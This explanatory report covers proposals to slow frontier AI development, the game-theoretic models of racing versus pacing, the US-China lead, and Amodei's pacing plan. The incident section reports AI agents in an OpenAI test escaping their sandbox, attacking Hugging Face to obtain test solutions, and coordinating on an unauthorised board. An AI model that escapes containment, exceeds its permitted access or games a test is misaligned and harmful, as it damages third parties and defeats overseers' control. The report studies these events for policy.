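# Global or Western-only coordination to slow AI development, and the roles of China and the United Nations

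## What would an AI slowdown be, and who would have to agree to it?

An AI slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast developers make frontier AI more capable. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them, which is done by companies and institutes called labs. In 2026 the heads of the leading American labs publicly supported slowing down. Most of the other strong labs are Chinese, so the debate soon turned to whether a slowdown could work without China, and who could organise one that included it.

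The term "AI slowdown" is used for quite different measures. A pause is a temporary halt to training models beyond a stated limit. In the best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), signatories called on every lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A slowdown in the narrower sense, which its supporters often call pacing, lets training continue but lowers the rate of progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, advocates this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under his plan, labs would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A third measure is a ban on particular uses. For example, the European Union's AI Act has since February 2025 prohibited certain systems that score people on their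 social behaviour, but that prohibition does not limit how capable a model may become.

Some proposals fit more than one of these categories. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. This is a pause that would end when those conditions are met rather than on a set date. The call has drawn more than 134,000 signatures.

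### How labs build a frontier model, and where a government could intervene

An AI lab trains a single model by running tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. Analysts usually measure this effort in compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, and count it in operations (FLOP) or in chips.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the longer and more expensive stage, software feeds the model a huge amount of text and other data and adjusts its parameters, or weights, until it predicts that data well. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. In the second stage, refinement, engineers train the model further on good answers, human ratings, and tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. Refinement turns a predictor of text into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks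 without supervision. The lab then tests the model, uses it internally and, usually, sells access to it.

Governments have the most control over chips, which are physical goods from a handful of manufacturers. Export controls, mainly American, already limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the US Department of Commerce has since tightened its rules on data centres in Asia that rent capacity to Chinese firms, and that one Chinese lab has allegedly postponed releases as a result.

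Training is harder to observe from outside, but a government could cap a lab's compute or restrict how far the lab may automate its own research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats such limits as the most representative case for pacing so far. Refinement is difficult to limit because a lab can do much of it in smaller runs that look like ordinary use of the same chips.

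Release is the easiest step to regulate, and the US government has already done it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. ChinaTalk points out that holding back a release does not by itself slow capabilities, since the lab can keep building. Amodei's later proposals for federal law would close that gap. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, they would let regulators block training and internal use as well as sales.

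All of this assumes that the lab keeps control of its model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the trained weights, which anyone with the hardware can run and modify and no government can recall. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model, also lets a trailing lab gain some of the leader's capabilities at much lower cost. Tom's Hardware calls it the widely presumed source of much Chinese progress, though several of China's leading labs deny this. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding behind one another. The term also covers copying published techniques, reusing proven efficiency gains and sometimes stealing secrets. Because the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's in these ways, a limit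 on one affects the other.

Supporters of a slowdown most often cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, as the reason to act quickly. If each model shortens the wait for the next, progress could become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. Amodei believes that recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry. A government could try to limit the share of a lab's research done by AI, but inspectors would need access to the lab to know whether it complied.

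### The labs

The main American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), followed by younger companies such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and the AI divisions of Alibaba and ByteDance. Few major developers are based elsewhere. Mistral AI in France is the best-known independent one, and Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, the top American model in late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, and the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

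### How the demand for a slowdown grew

The 2023 letter appeared on 22 March, when GPT-4 was new. Its signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The labs would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but it did not produce a pause. Research continued, as the explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records, and current systems are far more powerful than the original GPT-4.

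Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The signatories did have an answer, since they asked for protocols and new regulators, but his objection concerns alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the systems they worry about now.

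An accident in July 2026 made the worry concrete. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its production infrastructure, and within a week OpenAI admitted that the system was its own, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with reduced refusals (OpenAI, 2026). According to the company's explanation, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment, reached a machine with internet access, and targeted Hugging Face because it might host solutions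 to the test.

The research institute METR found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Early accounts had suggested that only one or two agents were involved. METR and a second group, Redwood Research, reviewed only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine (Fortune, 2026).

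A leading lab lost control of hundreds of its own agents during an internal test. As Amodei concedes, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, but that is a forecast, and others may reasonably doubt it.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The blogger thezvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories' one request is for the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

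The signatories ask Washington for tools to arrange and govern a slower pace in the automation of AI development, the process that could feed recursive self-improvement. This request is narrower than much of the commentary on it. The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they set no date, no limit on training and no commitments for the labs. They do not mention China, although they do write that competitive pressure keeps every company and every country from slowing on its own. The 2023 letter had demanded immediate action at a stated threshold, whereas these signatories want tools that somebody might use later.

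The statement had broad support at the top of the American industry and little elsewhere. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day of publication and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, together about 98 per cent. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories. thezvi cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's workforce signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. SpaceXAI was notably absent.

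Seventy signatories left public comments, and they agree on little beyond the request itself. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a researched plan than an improvised one. The signatories also disagree about who should be in charge. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic considers voluntary commitments inadequate and wants binding regulation now.

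The signatories also disagree about China. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Dylan Moore of OpenAI insists that the United States keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance. His colleague Alex Zhao expects coordination among American labs to be feasible, perhaps even straightforward, and sees an arms race with China as the larger threat. These views come from the 6 per cent of signatories who chose to comment, so they show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

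The supporter thezvi argues that the wording was deliberately vague so that people could sign without accepting any particular account of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained in reply that the wording plays down the risk. The demand soon had more powerful backers. On 12 September, Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis all endorsed the general direction of Amodei's essay within hours of its publication. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, takes their concern to be real but warns against overlooking their competitive, financial and political interests.

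### Three possible arrangements

A single company can slow down without anyone else's consent. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research inside the company continued. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight, had already told Fortune (2026) that such ad hoc decisions are a good first step but fall short of "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

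A Western-only slowdown would require an agreement among American and allied companies and governments, without China. The governments would probably have to take part, because competition law makes it risky for rival firms to agree on limits among themselves. The slowdown could begin without a treaty. ChinaTalk argues that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with Beijing to regulate its own labs.

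A global slowdown would bind every country able to build frontier AI, including China. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a signatory of the staff letter, thinks a commitment by the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and that other countries would follow. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's earlier proposal for a pause as this type of slowdown. Under that interpretation, frontier labs in several countries would stop together, each able to verify that the others had stopped, and the pause would not work if either the United States or China stayed out.

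## Why might a slowdown fail if some developers stay out?

A lab that slows down loses customers and revenue to labs that do not, while everyone, including those other labs, benefits from the lower risk of disaster. Each developer and each country therefore has a reason to leave the slowing to others. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps to work out when they will act on that reason.

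### A game with two players

Suppose two sides must each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to slow down or race. Each side's payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that side. If both slow down, each gets 3, because they enjoy the benefits of AI with little danger. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| | Side 2 slows | Side 2 races |
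|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 slows** | 3 for each | 0 for Side 1, 4 for Side 2 |
| **Side 1 races** | 4 for Side 1, 0 for Side 2 | 1 for each |

If Side 2 slows, Side 1 gets a payoff of 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If Side 2 races, Side 1 gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Side 1 does better by racing in both cases, and so does Side 2. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down does not help, because each side gains by breaking it. According to the online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, this is the structure behind the familiar argument that if "we" do not build the technology, "they" will, and that would be worse.

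The table's payoff of 4 for racing alone leaves out the danger that the racer loses control of its own system and is harmed too. Suppose this danger cuts the payoff from 4 to 2, and nothing else changes.

| | Side 2 slows | Side 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 slows** | 3 for each | 0 for Side 1, 2 for Side 2 |
| **Side 1 races** | 2 for Side 1, 0 for Side 2 | 1 for each |

If the other side slows, a side now gets 3 from slowing and 2 from racing. If the other side races, it gets 0 from slowing and 1 from racing. Both sides slowing and both sides racing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

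Which outcome the two sides reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let p be the probability, as Side 1 sees it, that Side 2 will slow. Slowing is then worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p. Slowing is the better choice when 3p > 1 + p, which means p is above one half. A side that thinks its rival will probably cheat will race, even though it would rather they both slowed. In a coordination game like this one, a promise to slow can help if the other side has good reason to believe it.

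Much of the argument over a slowdown is about which of these tables is closer to the truth. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, works out when each one applies. In its model, one of two countries is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for human thinking on most tasks. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs also fall by c. A cautious country facing an accelerating one wins with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and that gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B).

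The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from abandoning caution exceeds c, the shared harm from an accelerated AGI, and in a coordination game if the gain is smaller. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2, so joint caution is stable once c is above 2.

This model assumes that one accelerating country is enough to cause the full harm to both, so a second racer adds no danger. Racing is therefore always the best response to a racing rival. Abraham and her co-authors list this assumption among those they would like to relax. It matters a good deal, since a second reckless developer probably does make things worse.

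If the two countries choose repeatedly between racing and caution until AGI arrives, each can threaten to race permanently if the other ever races. That threat can keep both cautious, provided that each can detect cheating. When winning is tempting, cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI seems unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the steady returns from ordinary progress then matter more than the prize for winning. A slowdown therefore becomes harder to agree on as AGI gets closer.

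In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive the second table from premises held by people who favour racing. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race makes both war between great powers and loss of control more likely. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding a cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

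### More rivals, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest of the formal models. Any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The number e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

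A team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own, can improve its chance of winning by lowering its safety level s. For a tiny reduction, that chance rises in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n teams in the race, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the reduction makes that win less safe. The gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team settles on s = µ/(en), or on complete safety if that figure is above 1.

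With enmity (e) and µ both at 1, the risk of disaster is 80 per cent for five teams. If three of them dropped out and the other two raced on, the risk would still be 50 per cent. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. If it were halved, two teams would take every precaution, but five would still run a risk of 60 per cent.

More surprisingly, the risk rises when all the teams know one another's capabilities. The same formulas then give 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. The leader can see a close rival behind it and cuts its safety just enough to stay in front. Extra teams generally increase the risk, but they can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

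This model is seriously limited as a test of whether rivals can hold each other to an agreement, because its teams choose once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

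Whether the firms race depends mainly on the hazard, roughly the yearly chance of disaster from racing. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, both racing and pacing (keeping to the safe pace) are equilibria, and when the hazard is high, only pacing is. Suppose that a year of full-speed work by both firms raises their profits by about 10 per cent, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. Two evenly matched firms then do better by pacing than by racing forever if the hazard is above about 5 per cent a year.

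Fudenberg and Koh also find that a leader whose rival will not stop races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then waits until either safety research or the rival catches up. The rival adds no danger while it is behind, because the risk comes from whoever is in front. This is the most encouraging formal result for a slowdown that begins with one side, although the leader gives up its lead by waiting.

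Their result on information is the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues'. If a firm can build capabilities in secret and reveal them only at release, it can gain a larger lead before its rival responds, so pacing becomes harder to sustain. Both results make sense. Knowing how strong a rival is can tempt a leader to cut corners, but for an agreement it matters more that a firm can't punish a rival for speeding up if it can't see it happening.

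Two of the model's assumptions are open to doubt. The first is that firms weigh only their own lost profits when they consider a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that concern for anyone else would make pacing easier. The second is that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the labs do. If Amodei is right that researchers learn little about dangerous systems from weak ones, a halt would slow safety research too, and waiting would improve safety less than the model implies.

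### When one side is ahead

These models mostly concern evenly matched rivals, or firms. The United States is ahead of China, so in a Western-only slowdown the leader would restrain itself while the follower did not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models that situation directly, with two states that choose between racing and pausing. The preprint, by a group at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

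The result depends on four parameters. The capability gap is how far the frontrunner leads the laggard. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (a state loses nothing by coming second) to 1 (the winner takes all). C measures how bad losing control would be, with C = 1 meaning as bad as a safe win would be good. σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins.

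The paper derives four outcomes from these. Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Trust, either result can last, as in the second table above. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas give the following ranges for C. In the second row, the frontrunner has a lead large enough to win 88 per cent of the time if both states behave alike.

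| | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **States are level** | below 1.6 | none | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| **One state has a large lead** | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | none | above 3.6 |

When one state is well ahead, under some conditions it pauses out of self-interest and its rival does not, an outcome the model calls Subversion. The rival's chance of winning then rises from 12 per cent to 38 per cent, which is the simplest argument against a Western-only slowdown. Yet in the same model, the leader's pause also lowers the overall risk of catastrophe, from 15 per cent when both race to about 6 per cent, because the more careful state still wins more often than not.

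These figures are sensitive to the inputs. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, two level states would need a C of about 2.9, rather than 1.6, for a joint pause to be stable. The 15 per cent is the paper's own estimate, which it places between median forecasts of human extinction, around 5 per cent, and a survey figure of 31 per cent for bad or extremely bad outcomes. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a joint pause to about 0.8. In his column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha quotes President Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" and writes that such talk sets W to its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement.

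The word "pause" is also misleading here, because one state still goes on to win the race even when both pause. The states are choosing between careful and hasty development, so the model is a better guide to a slowdown than to a ban. The model also gives both states the same C, although whether the laggard races depends on its own view of the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, but they rely mostly on expert letters, American polls, and the American and British safety policies of 2023 and 2024, which are thin evidence of what leaders in Beijing think.

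Sinha calls Amodei's plan "a Subversion document" because it assumes that China will not stop and tries to hold it back with export controls. He says the preprint found that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, rather than when it has fewer chips. The preprint never states this, but its formulas support it. Fewer chips would widen the capability gap, and the wider the gap, the more the laggard must fear catastrophe before it agrees to pause. Export controls could make it safer for the United States to slow down, but on this model they would not persuade China to join.

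Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that near-equals should make a deal. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners on the starting line should agree to cancel. The analogy assumes that they can cancel together and trust each other not to run. In the Leuven model, too, a joint pause becomes stable at a lower C between equals (1.6) than when one state has a large lead (3.6). But until C reaches 8.9, a pause between equals still depends on trust, and one side's suspicion is enough to restart the race.

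### How the work escapes

In all these models, each side is a single player making one decision. Real slowdowns have limited coverage, and work can move outside it without anyone breaking the rules.

The simplest way a slowdown confined to a few labs could fail is that a rival lab takes over the chips they stop using. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, points out that the top frontier labs do not use much of the world's AI compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's count of chips. If Anthropic and OpenAI trained less, these companies could use the spare chips themselves or rent them to someone else.

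Customers can also move to developers who stay out. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council that his company used a Chinese model to help fight off OpenAI's agents because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. The Indian Express article *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* also cites lower prices as a reason Chinese AI has gained users worldwide. Switching to existing models does not directly speed up the frontier, but revenue pays for the next round of training.

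Staff and investors are harder to keep in place than chips. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic took years of experience with them. A pause in one country would give its researchers a reason to take jobs in another, and its investors a reason to fund developers there. No comparable slowdown has happened, so how many would leave is a guess. Visas, pay, family and export rules on technical knowledge would keep some people from moving.

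A lab does not need to be near its computers, so if its government capped training at home, it could train in data centres abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of planned capacity in very large projects outside the United States, China and Europe, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe in 2031. Australia, Malaysia and Japan have further sites of several hundred megawatts in preparation. Some of these projects will fail, but labs could use those that succeed to avoid a cap at home. The recent American rules on renting chips in Asia to Chinese firms are meant to close this kind of loophole.

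Developers who stay out can keep using published weights, the one route that no later agreement can close. Refining an open-weight model, or building agents on top of it, takes far less compute than training a model from scratch. But building a much stronger model than the published one still takes a large number of chips, so compute is the best starting point for deciding who must take part.

### The smallest group that would work

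The United States and China are both indispensable to a slowdown. They account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg drew from Epoch AI's model database in August 2026. Hardware is divided less evenly between them. As of May 2025, according to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large GPU clusters (groups of AI chips working together) and China had 15 per cent. Europe 2031 cites a later figure of about 11 per cent for the AI compute that China owns, measured by electrical power. The first figure for China is based on where the machines are located and the second on who owns them, so the two do not show that China's share fell.

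A deal between Washington and Beijing would cover almost everyone who could break it today. But it would have to bind every lab in each country, because the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model depends on the number of teams rather than countries.

Who could join the race later depends on the chip supply chain. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts world AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. It relies on Japanese equipment and chemicals and on lithography machines from the Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind. South Korean companies produce most of the fast memory that goes with the chips. Having these four governments in the agreement would make it hard for an outsider to buy its way to the frontier, which any buyer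 with enough money could otherwise do. Beijing claims Taiwan and would object to its signing as a state, but Washington can already restrict much of what TSMC makes through its rules on American designs and tools.

| Countries | What they control | What happens if they stay out |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China | Nearly all frontier training | A major developer races on |
| Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Chips, chipmaking machines, memory, materials | New entrants can buy the hardware |
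| Gulf states, Malaysia and other hosts | Sites and electricity | Labs can train abroad, unless the owners or sellers of the chips prevent it |

The Gulf states and other countries that host data centres have less independent power than the size of those centres suggests. They buy chips designed by American companies, and American companies own many of the machines. As long as the US government controls chip sales, it can require buyers to accept a limit on training. The host countries' cooperation would help, mainly by giving access to the sites, but a deal could start without them.

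So the smallest workable group has two members that must restrain themselves and four that must restrict what they sell. This is close to Dean Ball's view that a commitment by the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The group would probably have to grow. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 China will own around 15 per cent of AI compute, Europe 5 per cent and other countries outside the United States 11 per cent. Training is also becoming more efficient. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters. As capable models become cheaper to build, more countries could build one. Huawei's small but growing share of the chip market will also weaken the four suppliers' leverage over China.

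Wider restrictions hurt countries that did not start the race. Sinha, writing from India, points out that every tool for slowing China would also slow a country in third place. A government in that position may see a chip embargo as a way for the two leading countries to stay ahead, and so would have little reason to help enforce it.

### Why partial restraint might still work

The usual argument is that if the leader slows, the follower will catch up and pass it. This treats the follower's speed as fixed, but followers have less to copy when the leader slows. OpenAI claimed in 2025 that DeepSeek's r1 model was a distillation of GPT-4o, although it published no evidence. Goldstein and Salib observe that, if true, this raises doubts about whether Chinese labs could build the strongest models from scratch.

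Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage to coming second would change their game. Under their formula, if the second country gained more than the first (B larger than A), accelerating would be the worse choice whatever the rival did, and the race would stop by itself. Few people believe the advantage is that large, but a smaller one still weakens the temptation to race by narrowing the gap between A and B.

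But copying can only bring a follower up to the leader's level. After that, the follower must do its own research to advance, and what it does depends on its chips and talent. The leader's restraint slows the follower's progress and delays the point at which it must decide whether to move ahead.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejects the idea that anyone is trapped in the race. "The race is not a law of nature: it is the product of choices," he told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, and he blamed the companies' own choices. The companies have said they would slow down if they could, and he replied that they can. At the same meeting, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, as Yeni Şafak reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

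Bengio told the Council not to count on the companies stopping by themselves, however. He asked for licences, compulsory liability insurance and a duty on developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train or deploy it. In game-theoretic terms, he wants governments to change the payoffs. In the first table, where racing is always the better choice, a fine of slightly more than 1 point on any side that races would lower the payoff from racing alone to less than 3 and from racing together to less than 0. Slowing would then be the better choice whatever the other side does.

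A government can impose such a fine on its own labs, so Bengio's argument is strong against companies that blame each other for the pace. It is weaker between countries, because no authority can fine the United States or China. Each would have to accept the penalty voluntarily and believe that the other would pay it too.

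## How long could the United States and its allies slow down without China?

The United States and its allies could slow down alone for about as long as their lead over China lasts, which available estimates put at a few months. They would gain more time if Chinese progress also slowed because Chinese labs had less to copy or too few chips. The best-known case for starting without China depends on both. Amodei made it in two essays in September and November 2026.

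### Amodei's plan

The September plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order. The first is to place outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, with access like an employee's. Staff from a body such as METR would check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to judge its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank regulators already sometimes station supervisors among a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with evaluators. Evaluators make it possible to tell whether a lab that promised to slow down has done so, though they do not slow development themselves.

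Labs in democratic countries would slow down together by adopting common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, and a government could either exempt the labs from it or impose the limits itself.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) favours a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The law would bind every lab in the country at once, so rival labs would not have to negotiate an agreement among themselves. The remaining step is to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls in place.

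He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are too great to give up, and developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but he does not want to give up the American lead. These aims conflict, and he acknowledges that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). He writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world (quoted in KNBA, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He therefore wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*).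 He asks Washington to refuse China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation. He also asks it to crack down on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

### How large is the lead?

Nobody has measured the American lead directly. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says only that American systems are "at least several months" ahead and calls such estimates uncertain.

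Epoch AI's figure compares models by whether their weights are public, not by country. It works as a rough guide to China because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have started to keep their best models to themselves. If so, the open-weight gap overstates China's lag. The British estimate compares Chinese models with the frontier, but it covers only two models and one kind of skill.

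Both estimates also leave out models that labs use only internally. OpenAI was already testing a model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Chinese labs may have unreleased models too. By December the estimates were five to seven months old, as long as the lead they describe. The Artificial Analysis scores are more recent and show a clear gap between the best American and Chinese models, but they measure it in points rather than months.

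In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's first essay, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He thinks Amodei neglects manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and much else that makes a country powerful. Anthropic partly agrees, warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and armed forces. A limit on training would not stop either side from speeding up adoption.

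The hardware gap is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4 per cent of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. According to another study it cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. These figures are projections, and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit commercially from limits on them.

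A compute gap does not translate directly into a lead in months. Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the chips. Anthropic attributes this to their talent, to American chips obtained through loopholes, and to distillation. Their small lag may also mean that extra compute gives less of a lead than Anthropic assumes.

### How much time would a lead buy?

A short calculation shows how a lead converts into extra time. It is an original illustration, not a published forecast.

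Suppose the leader is L months ahead of the follower and both have been advancing at the same pace. The leader then slows to a fraction f of that pace. A share d of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, through distillation and copied techniques, and this share slows too.

If we measure progress in months at the old pace, then during each month of the slowdown the leader advances by f and the follower by (1 − d) + df. The gap therefore shrinks by (1 − d)(1 − f) each month, and the follower catches up after L/((1 − d)(1 − f)) months. The leader falls 1 − f further behind its old schedule each month, so its total delay when the follower catches up is L/(1 − d) months.

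The fraction f does not appear in that last formula. Suppose the lead is four months and the follower copies nothing (d = 0). If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up in four months. If the leader goes at half speed, it takes eight months, and at three-quarters speed, sixteen. In every case the leader ends up four months behind its old schedule, so slowing more gently makes the slowdown last longer without adding to the total delay.

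| Lead at the start | Delay if d = 0 | Delay if d = 1/3 | Delay if d = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
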